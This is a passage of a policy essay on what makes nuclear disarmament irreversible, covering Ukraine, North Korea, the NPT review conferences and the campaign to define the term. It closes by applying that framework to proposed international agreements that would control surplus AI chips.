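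The security account explains the timing well but what came next less fully, because South Africa turned its renunciation into a source of prestige. It campaigned for disarmament with the New Agenda Coalition and ratified the prohibition treaty in 2019. But South Africa has faced no serious threat of invasion since 1990, so both accounts predict that it would stay disarmed. Argentina and Brazil raise the same difficulty. They ended their weapons programmes as military rule gave way to democracy and their rivalry faded. That rivalry has not returned, so their commitment remains untested.

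Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests, later made opposition to nuclear weapons part of its national identity and joined the prohibition treaty. Belarus, by contrast, removed the goal of being nuclear-free from its constitution in 2022 and agreed the next year to host Russian nuclear weapons. It has not built or acquired any of its own, but it has abandoned much of its public commitment, which it could do without a factory or fissile material.

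Ukraine is the hardest test because it later suffered the kind of attack that nuclear weapons are supposed to deter. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

The dispute over whether Ukraine made a mistake in giving up its nuclear warheads is partly about whether it could have used them. Ford argues that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could neither maintain the warheads nor use them effectively. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant to make new warheads. Those who regret the decision argue that Ukraine had a large missile industry and might have gained control in time. They can also argue that even uncertain control might have made Moscow more cautious. Nobody can settle this, because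 keeping the warheads would also have changed Ukraine's relations with the West and with Russia from the start.

Ukrainian official statements about the 1994 settlement have changed considerably since it was made. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that Ukraine might have reason to doubt the whole settlement. In October 2024 he said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership in an alliance such as NATO, and then denied that it was seeking the weapons. That December the foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum a monument to short-sightedness. In a February 2025 interview Zelensky again raised the return of nuclear weapons as a possible answer if NATO membership took many years.

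These statements are partly bargaining, since each puts pressure on the governments that could offer Ukraine an alliance. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that renunciation makes nuclear weapons unthinkable, and they fit the security account better. Ukraine has not, however, begun an open programme or left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It depends on Western governments that would object strongly, it could not produce fissile material quickly, and Russia might attack any plant it built. South Africa apparently no longer wants nuclear weapons, whereas Ukraine has regained some of its wish for them but is restrained by these obstacles and risks.

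Other countries have drawn opposite lessons from the war. Gibbons and Herzog describe two groups that both see the danger of wars involving nuclear-armed states, one of which wants disarmament and the other stronger deterrence.

### Whether politics decides everything

The argument for treating political irreversibility as the only kind that matters is that a determined government can overcome any other obstacle to rearming. It can rebuild factories, retrain staff, make new fissile material, and leave or break a treaty. On this view, only its unwillingness to rearm protects other states.

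Mayhew and colleagues accept much of this. They think lasting disarmament would need inspection, governments willing to act on a violation and, "perhaps the most difficult part", no stimulus to rearm. Ford goes further, arguing that advocates should begin with the rivalries and fears that make states want nuclear weapons, well before drafting treaty clauses or inspection procedures.

The argument wrongly assumes that a state's determination to rearm is fixed. It can fade when a government falls, a threat passes or foreign pressure builds. A barrier can therefore prevent rearmament without being unbreakable, as long as it holds until the state no longer wants to rearm.

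A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a government decides to rearm, and p is the chance in any year that it or a successor drops the project. If the work takes t years, the chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = (1 − p)^t

The table applies this to the reversal times from the invented state that gave up 100 warheads.

| What the state had done | Reversal time | Chance of finishing if p is 5 per cent | Chance of finishing if p is 20 per cent |
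|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the warheads | 2 months | 99 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Dismantled them and stored the pits | 2 years | 90 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Destroyed the pits and disposed of their material | 5 years | 77 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Also disposed of spare material and destroyed the plants that produce it | 9 years | 63 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Also destroyed its pit factory | 11 years | 57 per cent | 9 per cent |

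A state with stored warheads can rearm almost as soon as it decides to. If rearming would take nine years, the state will probably finish if its resolve holds and give up if it wavers. Politics therefore matters most where the physical and institutional barriers to rearming are low or the government's determination to rearm is unusually stable.

The calculation leaves out effects that could make rearmament more or less likely. A project may become harder to cancel as it gains staff and political supporters, and a state that wants only ten warheads will finish much sooner. But a leader who expects to leave office before the first warhead is ready has less reason to start. Delay also gives other governments time to detect the work and offer the state protection or threaten it with sanctions.

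Ford gives evidence for the objection but draws a different lesson from it. He describes how the United States shrank its weapons industry after the Cold War until it could no longer make significant numbers of additional weapons. By the time of his 2024 speech, the last two administrations had started to rebuild it, which he calls "difficult, slow, and expensive" work. If a rich state that never intended to disarm cannot quickly restore its capacity, these barriers do impede rearmament.

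He fears, however, that this weakness has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. He offers no direct evidence for this, and both countries have other reasons to expand. But the possibility matters because a physical barrier in one country could weaken political restraint in another. The risk is greatest when one side accepts the barrier and its rivals do not.

### Recognising it only afterwards

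Counting warheads and measuring uranium enrichment cannot show inspectors what a future government will want. A state that has stayed disarmed for 30 years may have lost all interest in the weapons, or may never have faced a threat serious enough to revive it. A Carnegie Endowment book chapter names 13 countries and territories that avoided or abandoned weapons programmes, including Germany, Japan, South Africa and Ukraine. It warns that all of them could afford to build the weapons and could find reasons to do so.

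Indirect signs of political commitment include opinion polls, election programmes, national laws and the sanctions a government expects. These reflect attitudes under present conditions, but irreversibility depends on how people would think after an invasion or the loss of an ally. The signs are also less informative in a dictatorship, where polls are less reliable and one person's change of mind may be enough to reverse the policy.

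Rodgers and Williams conclude that time is "the enemy of irreversibility", and the INF Treaty is an example. It looked politically secure for both the United States and the Soviet Union when it was signed because, they point out, reversal would have damaged Reagan and Gorbachev personally and governments almost everywhere had welcomed the treaty. But Reagan left office in January 1989 and Gorbachev in December 1991, and later leaders had staked much less on it.

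Ukraine gave an even clearer sign in March 2012, when it finished sending its remaining highly enriched uranium to Russia. A government hoping to recover a nuclear option would hardly have done that. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and Ukrainian leaders began to speak of their country's disarmament with regret. But the uranium is still gone, so a Ukrainian government that decided to build a weapon would first have to find or make more.

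## Why the nuclear-weapon states left the term undefined

Even if the five nuclear-weapon states could have defined "irreversibility" and gained from leaving it open, that would not prove they kept it vague on purpose, because a government can benefit from a gap that nobody planned. The five governments also have different arsenals and often disagree, so they may not have had the same reasons for leaving the term undefined.

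### What the five demanded of North Korea

The five nuclear-weapon states have been more specific about other countries' weapons. In October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, all five voted for UN Security Council resolution 1718. It required North Korea to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner", and to give IAEA inspectors whatever access they needed to people, documents, equipment and facilities.

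The passages on irreversibility that the five nuclear-weapon states accepted in 2000 and 2010 mention neither weapons factories nor access of this kind. Other governments have been even stricter with North Korea. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, 70 countries urged it to abandon its ballistic missiles in the same irreversible way at a 2019 session of the Preparatory Committee, which meets in the years before each Review Conference.

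The difference has a legal basis, since the Council treats North Korea's weapons as illegal while the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five as nuclear-weapon states. The Council did not explain, even in resolution 1718, how hard rebuilding would have to be. That gap mattered in 2018, when North Korea announced that it had destroyed its Punggye-ri test site. It invited foreign journalists but no technical observers, and it did not call the destruction irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues report suspicions that North Korea is now rebuilding the site.

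The resolution therefore shows only that the five could list what must be eliminated and who may inspect it. The United States and Russia had come closer to a definition in 1994, when they took irreversibility to mean keeping surplus fissile material out of new weapons. That meaning is narrow, but inspectors could check whether it was met, and two of the five had adopted it six years before the parties agreed on step 5.

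North Korea has since used the word to rule out disarmament. In September 2022 it passed a law on its nuclear forces, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, declared that the country's status as a nuclear power had become irreversible. The law is a weak obstacle to disarmament, because the assembly that passed it can repeal it. Kim's declaration is a stronger one, since he would lose face by bargaining the weapons away. If a government's stated intention were enough to make something irreversible, North Korea's claim about its arsenal would be as valid as France's claim about its closed plants. A useful definition therefore has to include something outsiders can check.

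### What the five reported

Under the 2010 action plan, the parties should report regularly on how they are carrying it out. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states could have used these reports to explain what irreversibility meant for its own forces. Norway and the United Kingdom examined the reports to the 2015 Review Conference, along with later ones from China and the United Kingdom, and found very little about irreversibility.

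| State | Mentions of irreversibility | What the state was writing about |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two in 2015 | Arms control methods that it and Russia had explained to the other three; North Korea |
| Russia | One in 2015 | Its readiness to continue reducing its weapons |
| China | None in 2015, one in 2019 | Cuts by the states with the largest arsenals |
| United Kingdom | None in 2015, two in 2019 | Inspections that would give confidence in disarmament; North Korea |
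| France | Four in 2015 | Its Pacific test site (twice); its closed production plants; North Korea |

Three of these ten mentions concern North Korea, and China's refers to other states' arsenals. Only France used the word for specific measures it had taken itself. Russia said it was ready for "verified and irreversible" reductions, but added that it would consider the strategic situation and anything that might affect strategic stability, which is roughly a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. This qualification left Russia free to decide whether to make such reductions.

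The oddest omission is that the American and Russian reports describe the dilution of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, the largest disposal of its kind, without calling it irreversible. Norway and the United Kingdom offer several possible reasons for thin reporting on irreversibility: the principle is unclear, it is hard to report on, states see no need to report on it, or they have done nothing worth mentioning. Neither the second nor the last reason can apply to the uranium, since both governments gave details of its dilution. They may have found the principle unclear or seen no need to invoke it. They may also have feared that others would hold the rest of their stocks to the same standard, though there is no direct evidence for this.

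Counting uses of the term has limits, because a state can do something irreversible without using the word. The United Kingdom helped write the review and is also one of the states it examines, but the review still identifies the UK's 2015 report as one of the two that never mention the term.

### Who gained from the vagueness

The United States had the most obvious reason to leave the principle undefined, because it keeps both intact warheads and the pits of dismantled ones in reserve. If the parties had defined a cut as irreversible only once a state has destroyed the warhead and its pit, other governments could have cited both stocks as proof that American reductions fell short.

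The United Kingdom benefited more recently from the lack of a definition. In 2010 it promised to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In March 2021 it abandoned that target and raised the ceiling to 260. Critics argued that this was contrary to article VI of the treaty, but they could not cite an agreed meaning of irreversibility that barred a state from reversing an announced reduction. Eight months later the United Kingdom co-wrote the working paper calling for a clearer principle.

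France and China had less to gain from leaving the term undefined. A definition that credited states for demolishing factories would have favored France, which had closed its plants before 2000. A requirement to destroy retired warheads would have mainly affected the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were far larger than China's.

American policy around 2005 suggests that vague commitments have another advantage, since governments rarely need to disown them. The George W. Bush administration no longer supported all thirteen steps agreed in 2000. It had left the treaty limiting missile defences, which the parties had wanted to preserve in step 7, and it opposed ratifying the test-ban treaty, which they had called for in step 1. The 2005 Review Conference spent more than two weeks on procedure, partly because the United States resisted references to the 2000 document. The best-known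 American objections were to steps that set a definite task. Step 5, on irreversibility, set none, and the term returned in the 2010 text.

### Five explanations

The parties could have agreed on a vague text without any bad faith because they needed consensus, and a clear definition would have given each of them something to reject. They have treated the companion principle of transparency in much the same way, and BASIC (2026), a British research organisation, finds that "conceptual ambiguity persists" there despite several working papers on the subject. But the need for consensus does not explain who would have objected to a clearer text, or why.

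The nuclear-weapon states may have left the term undefined because they wanted to keep the option of rearming. The verification partnership IPNDV warned in its 2018 paper that a state may refuse to try a disarmament measure if it sees no way to reverse it. Officials' answers to a survey for a 2025 study by Mayhew and colleagues give this some support. All three nuclear-weapon states in the survey agreed that disarmament should go step by step and preserve strategic stability at each stage. An official from one of them said that governments today are discussing limits on arsenals, not reductions. Two of the three disagreed that carrying out the commitments of 2000 and 2010 would increase confidence in their disarmament, whereas every non-nuclear-weapon state surveyed thought it would.

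These answers show reluctance to make a binding commitment, but hedging explains only why the five would resist a strict definition. A state could accept a precise but narrow definition and still keep its hedge. The American and Russian understanding of 1994, for example, left both countries free to keep reserve warheads and stored pits.

Secrecy may also have discouraged detail. The shape and weight of a pit are usually classified, and a nuclear-weapon state cannot let inspectors from other countries see how a warhead fits together. This is a good reason to be vague about how to verify dismantlement, but not a good reason to say nothing about factories or about uranium in forms that reveal no design. Mayhew and colleagues point out that destroying the pits removes much of the classified information and makes later inspection easier. All but one of the officials they surveyed thought that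 non-nuclear-weapon states could help to verify disarmament without seeing sensitive designs, and the remaining official was unsure.

The five may also have been unable to agree on a definition. Each government favours one that would require little more of it than it has already done or is willing to do. In the talks on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, Russia wanted irreversible cuts, but the treaty limited deployed warheads without requiring either side to destroy any. China wants the states with the largest arsenals to make drastic cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner", and says that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations when conditions are ripe. France points to the plants it has closed, and the United Kingdom to its work on inspection.

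The 2025 survey found similar divisions. Two nuclear-weapon states strongly disagreed that a disarming country's political declaration could give enough assurance that it was not rebuilding dismantled facilities, while one agreed. Two favoured restrictions on civil enrichment and reprocessing, and one strongly opposed them. The five states can still coordinate when the wording is loose enough, as in 2010, when they jointly promised steps towards "irreversible disarmament".

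Finally, the concept is hard to define, and states without nuclear weapons did not define it either. Many of them reaffirmed action 2 in their national reports without giving details. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group that includes Germany and Japan, drafted a reporting template to encourage fuller answers. Canada then listed the UN resolutions it had co-sponsored, and Australia listed its support for the test ban, safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones. Neither country explained what makes a disarmament measure irreversible. In the 2025 survey, non-nuclear-weapon states split evenly over whether to restrict civil nuclear activities, which would be one of the most effective measures available.

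These governments had no warheads to hold in reserve, so hedging cannot explain their vagueness. Like the five nuclear-weapon states when dealing with North Korea, they were more precise about other countries' duties than about their own. In papers of 2017 and 2019, the Non-Aligned Movement called for states to irreversibly eliminate their existing stocks of weapon material and irreversibly close their remaining test sites.

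The nuclear-weapon states most likely left the term undefined both to keep their options open and to reach consensus. States that wanted to keep reserves would have rejected a strict definition, and most of the others would have rejected one lenient enough to permit those reserves, but both groups could accept an undefined principle. If this explanation is right, the five knowingly accepted a vague term that suited several of them, though nobody needed to have made it vague on purpose. The evidence is mostly circumstantial because it comes from what governments did before and after the negotiations, not from the negotiations themselves.

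### The records that could settle it

The nuclear-weapon states would have left the term vague deliberately whether they wanted to protect secrets or keep their options open, though protecting secrets is the more innocent motive. The files on the 2000 conference should contain different evidence for each explanation.

| Explanation | What the files should contain |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | Competing definitions from several sides, and a chair who dropped them all |
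| Wish to keep a hedge | Instructions to oppose any wording that covered reserve warheads or stored pits |
| Secrecy | Objections from weapons laboratories or security officials to particular details |
| Disagreement among the five | Notes of their own meetings, with rival definitions |
| Difficulty of the concept | No proposed definition, and little or no discussion of step 5 |

The most useful documents would be the successive drafts of step 5, the instructions that capitals sent to their delegations, and the delegations' reports home. The five and the New Agenda Coalition negotiated much of the thirteen steps in private, so the coalition's members should have records too. If an early draft contained a definition and one of the five had ordered its delegation to remove it, the suspicion would be correct for at least that state.

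Some of these files may already be open. British departments normally transfer their records to the National Archives after 20 years, and American agencies review most classified documents for release after 25. Both governments can withhold papers on nuclear weapons. The equivalent files on the 2010 conference are not due until 2030 in Britain and 2035 in the United States.

In the 2025 consultations, Mayhew and colleagues used 16 interviews and an anonymous survey to ask officials what would make disarmament irreversible now. They did not ask why the officials' predecessors had left the word undefined a quarter of a century earlier, so the results don't explain that omission.

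### The Norwegian and British campaign

Since 2021, other parties have been able to see how the five nuclear-weapon states respond to proposals to clarify the term. Norway and the United Kingdom made the first in November of that year, in a working paper for the next Review Conference. They asked future conferences to give the principle "more specific substance", so that every party would at least know what others expected of it.

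The 2022 conference came close to adopting a modest version of this. In the draft final document, the parties would have accepted that ensuring irreversibility required further work, and encouraged states to build an understanding of how to apply it and to exchange information on what they were doing. The draft also stressed that the nuclear-weapon states should apply the principle when carrying out their article VI obligations. It did not define irreversibility, and the conference did not adopt the document.

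Meanwhile, the two governments looked for ideas and allies by holding meetings of officials and specialists with Wilton Park every March from 2022 to 2025. According to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025), the last meeting was meant to work out how to present the subject to the 2026 Review Conference and integrate it into the outcome.

They also gathered support through joint statements. The first, which Hiroshima for Peace dates to 3 August 2023, had only four sponsors: Austria, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records another in 2024 and a third in 2025, which was made on behalf of 30 states. Two other statements at the 2025 meeting had more support, one led by Ireland on transparency (58 states) and one led by Japan on disarmament education (94 states).

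The sponsors strengthened their wording as their numbers grew. In 2023 they said that the parties "could" explore the principle further, according to the UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. By 2025 this had become "should". Unlike the 2023 statement, the 2025 text, Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, also comes close to defining irreversibility. It describes a spectrum of mutually reinforcing elements, including legal, economic, social, political and technical measures, that make rebuilding nuclear capacities "as difficult as possible".

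Like the specialists' graded definitions, this one has no minimum standard, so a government could still claim to meet it by storing its warheads. The sponsors also say that nothing is ever truly irreversible, but that states can irreversibly eliminate weapons. These claims are compatible if the first means that states can always build replacements and the second means that they can't recover the weapons they eliminated.

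Norway delivered the statement again at the 2026 Review Conference, under the same title, on behalf of 39 states, about a fifth of the treaty's parties. Ten had joined since 2025, including Australia, Canada and Ukraine, and Ecuador was no longer on the list. The group is politically broad. It includes Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which belong to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, as well as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, the allies long believed to host American nuclear bombs.

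The sponsors are asking for a clearer principle, but they are such a mixed group that they needed vague wording to reach agreement, as the drafters did in 2000. They agree that disarmament becomes "significantly more irreversible" when states have a legally binding obligation to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but they do not say which treaty should contain the obligation. Austria can read the sentence as support for the prohibition treaty, while the United Kingdom, which rejects that treaty, can read it as a reference to some future agreement.

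The United Kingdom is the only nuclear-weapon state in the group. The absence of the other four is weak evidence that they see little to gain from a definition. It does not prove that they oppose one, since governments stay out of joint statements for many reasons.

A working paper called "The principle of irreversibility in nuclear disarmament" followed on 21 May 2026, the day before the conference ended. Its title and timing suggest that it is a written version of the joint statement. UNODA lists it as WP.71 and gives the author as "Multiple States" without naming them, so the listing is not evidence that the United Kingdom sponsored the paper or that any other nuclear-weapon state has joined the effort.

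### The drafts of 2026

Do Hung Viet, president of the 2026 conference, released a "Draft Zero" of the final document on 6 May (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). In 2022, delegates had waited until the final week for a comparable draft. A longer revision followed on 13 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

By 18 May delegates were discussing the next version, Rev.2. Its passage on irreversibility, verifiability and transparency, in paragraph 12 of the preamble, closely followed the 2022 draft. Russia called it unacceptable to single out article VI. It proposed that the parties reaffirm their commitment to apply the three principles to "their obligations under the Treaty", with no mention of disarmament commitments. Iran, by contrast, asked the conference to stress that the nuclear-weapon states in particular should apply the principles. The debate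 appears in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), which is an automatic transcript, not an official record.

Russia could defend its wording as agreed language, since it is almost identical to action 2 of the 2010 plan. But the change would have removed the special link between irreversibility and nuclear disarmament. The principle would have applied equally to a non-nuclear-weapon state's duty to accept safeguards, and Russia did not explain what an irreversible safeguard would be. Russia and Iran were arguing about whose conduct the principle should govern, and no one who commented on the paragraph that afternoon, including them, proposed a definition.

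Viet then cut the text heavily in search of agreement. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that he circulated Rev.3 on 21 May. According to an opinion article from InDepthNews, this draft had lost "virtually every meaningful disarmament commitment". In the United Nations' account of the closing session, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, Viet counts four versions, ending with Rev.4. The conference ended on 22 May without adopting any of them. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation had insisted on a sentence about Iran. Iran refused to accept it, so clearer wording on irreversibility could not have rescued the document.

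### Whether a definition would delay disarmament

Some supporters of disarmament would rather leave the term undefined. They fear that a nuclear-weapon state could refuse to reduce its arsenal until everyone agreed on what "irreversible" means, how to measure it and who should pay for the inspectors. Most non-nuclear-weapon states in the 2025 survey wanted disarmament to be adequately verifiable even if that made it harder to achieve, but several similarly warned that verification must not become "an excuse not to disarm". Many also suspected that governments invoke strategic stability to prevent cuts.

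Since 2023, the sponsors of the joint statement have said that efforts to understand irreversibility are "not a pre-requisite to commence nuclear disarmament" or to carry out commitments that the parties have already made. Past disarmament steps support this position. Russia diluted its surplus weapon uranium and France closed its production plants without any definition agreed by all the parties.

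However, the reply commits only the states that made it. The United Kingdom would find it awkward to postpone a cut because the term was unclear, but the United States, Russia, China and France have not endorsed the statement. Discussing the term also takes up diplomats' time. The sponsors want time for the subject in the next series of meetings, and a small delegation may have to choose between attending that discussion and attending a debate on actual reductions.

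New START has expired and military stockpiles are growing, so for now, working out a definition would delay little disarmament. Mayhew and colleagues observe that interest in developing the principle seems to be waning as relations between the parties worsen, and that governments must decide how much they value having solutions ready for when conditions improve. They also suggest that each party could work out its own position on what irreversibility means in concrete terms, which would not require consensus. The United Kingdom could begin by explaining whether raising its warhead ceiling in 2021 was consistent with the principle, which it has promoted since then.

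## Which kind of irreversibility an agreement on surplus AI chips would need

Several groups of researchers have recently proposed agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the specialised chips needed to build it. These proposals borrow features of nuclear treaties, such as declared sites, inspectors and withdrawal clauses. Such an agreement could leave a state with surplus AI chips, which it owns but is no longer allowed to use. The other parties would want to know how easily the state could start using them again.

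### Why chips are the proposed point of control

Developers train an AI model by running a long calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights. Using the finished model is called inference. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which makes chips practical to control, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). AI chips are expensive and specialised, and large groups of them are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

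Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Like fissile material, AI chips are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. But factories are still producing them in large numbers, while four of the five nuclear-weapon states have stopped making fissile material for weapons.

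Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. The parties would also have to agree on which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI processors and leaves open whether a violator could use the graphics chips in home computers instead.

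### What governments had agreed by late 2026

As of late November 2026, no government is known to have adopted such an agreement. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". One is a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would rely on chip registries and licences.

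The United States and China have so far agreed on talks and one general principle. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this principle, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

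Governments are also acting to secure the supply of chips and control who gets them. Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The United States also limits China's access through its own export rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened access to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

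Export controls do not take existing chips out of use, and a later administration could relax them, but they may still help with a future agreement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that checks on where exported chips are and who uses them could help monitor such an agreement. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger controls would improve the United States' bargaining position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

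### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their paper contains the full text, with commentary, of an example agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

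The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (the basic calculations a chip performs) and require approval for runs above 10^22. The United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each country could veto decisions of the technical body that operates the system.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. To move chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval.

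Broken, surplus or decommissioned chips would count as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction. Nobody could salvage their parts without permission. Parties could destroy chips only under supervision, because a state that claimed to have crushed 10,000 chips in private might have hidden them.

Under the draft, inspectors would count a chip whether or not its owner called it surplus, unlike under the nuclear texts of 2000 and 2010. But the draft does not require anyone to destroy a surplus chip, and it leaves the method of destruction to a future annex.

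Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap total annual production to prevent stockpiling. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a data centre were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

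The agreement would have no end date. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, much as under nuclear treaties. But before leaving, it would have to move its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. When the INF Treaty ended, for example, both sides were free to build the missiles it had banned.

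A government would have to do the most under this clause when it is least willing to cooperate. If it refused, the others could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could use sabotage or military force, which the draft allows for preventing superintelligence. The Council's consensus rule is another weakness, because the United States or China could block a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site) on its own territory.

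Other verification papers concentrate on finding chips and checking their use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite imagery and inspections of data centres and chip factories, but none for storing or destroying chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes keeping declared chips running and checking that they do only permitted tasks. Scher and Thiergart come closest to a storage method, proposing that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave.

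### Four ways to take a chip out of use

A state could switch its surplus chips off, put them in sealed custody, move them abroad or destroy them. The table applies the four senses of irreversibility to each option. The assessments are inferences from the nuclear cases, not findings of the chip papers.

| Treatment | Physical | Legal | Institutional | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off on site | Almost none | Depends on a ban on restarting | Almost none, since the staff and data centre remain | Weak, since owners will press for a restart |
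| Sealed custody | Weak | Strong if release needs the other side's consent | Depends on a lasting inspectorate | Moderate, since breaking the seals is an open breach |
| Moved abroad | Moderate, but only if remote use also stops | Depends on the host's duties too | Depends on the host and the custodians | Stronger, since seizure means a confrontation |
| Destroyed | Complete for the old chips, none for new ones | Still needs a ban on replacement | Almost none, since the factories remain | Weak, since new leaders may want replacements |

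Switching chips off is like taking warheads off missiles, because staff can reverse it with the equipment already there. Sealed custody is stronger, but only if the owner cannot withdraw the chips at will, which nuclear-weapon states can do with material under voluntary safeguards. If chip owners could do the same, others would learn that the chips had gone back into use, but custody would not prevent it.

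Moving chips abroad is a less effective way to prevent their reuse than exporting uranium. Russia could not use its diluted uranium once it was in American power stations, but a company can use a chip in another country over the internet. The chips would also have to be switched off or monitored, and both sides would need to trust the host state not to use them.

### An example with 100,000 chips

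Suppose an agreement makes 100,000 chips surplus, each as fast as an H100. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed in training, so assume they average 40 per cent of it. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations. These chips could do about 34 times as many in 100 days. The comparison is dated, but developers have published too little about many newer models to estimate their training compute confidently. The chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues calculate a time of less than three hours, because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at 50 per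 cent of their maximum speed.

As with warheads, reversing the removal takes the recovery time or the replacement time, whichever is shorter. The recovery times and production rates below are invented.

| What happened to the 100,000 chips | Recovery | Reversal if factories make 10,000 a month | Reversal if production stays stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off on site | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
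| Sealed in custody | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Held in another country | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Destroyed | Impossible | 10 months | Impossible |

If the factories keep working, destroying the chips delays reversal by only nine months more than custody would. If production has stopped, the state cannot replace the chips until the factories reopen. If that took two years, for example, replacement would take 34 months. But stopping production makes no difference to the first three rows, because the old chips are still the quickest source. To prevent reversal, the parties would have to deal with both the existing chips and the factories.

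A government that broke the agreement could start computing before it had replaced all 100,000 chips. If it began using each month's chips at the end of that month, it could complete the same 3.4 × 10^26 operations in about 260 days, compared with 100 days for the original stock. The first 10,000 chips would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. As with the disposal of uranium, destroying chips while production continues therefore delays a very large project much more than a small violation.

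The example also assumes that the state controls the factories or can buy from them. A state that imports all its chips could not replace them if its suppliers refused to sell. If two states each destroyed 100,000 chips and only one had factories, that state could replace its chips much sooner.

### The case for destruction

1. A government that breaks or leaves the agreement can use any surplus chip it gets back.
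2. Switching chips off, sealing them or sending them abroad prevents this only while inspectors, guards or a host government hold firm.
3. A destroyed chip stays out of use whatever those people do.
4. To replace it, the government needs a new chip, and making one takes time and is hard to hide.
5. Destruction therefore gives other governments the longest time to respond.

The first three premises are sound, but the fourth depends on whether the government's factories are still working normally. If they are, replacing the chips may take only months, and the work may look like ordinary business. If the factories have closed, the premise is much stronger. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if both the existing chips and the supply chain were gone.

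They nevertheless decided against requiring destruction. They accept that destroying chips would lengthen the "breakout time", the time between a government's decision to build superintelligence and its success. But they think inspectors could track chips and check how owners use them, so the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of the chips. That judgement depends on inspection methods working, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that several of the technical tools behind the international proposals, including meters built into chips, do not yet exist to the standard governments would need. The case for destroying chips grows stronger the less inspectors can learn about what the chips are doing.

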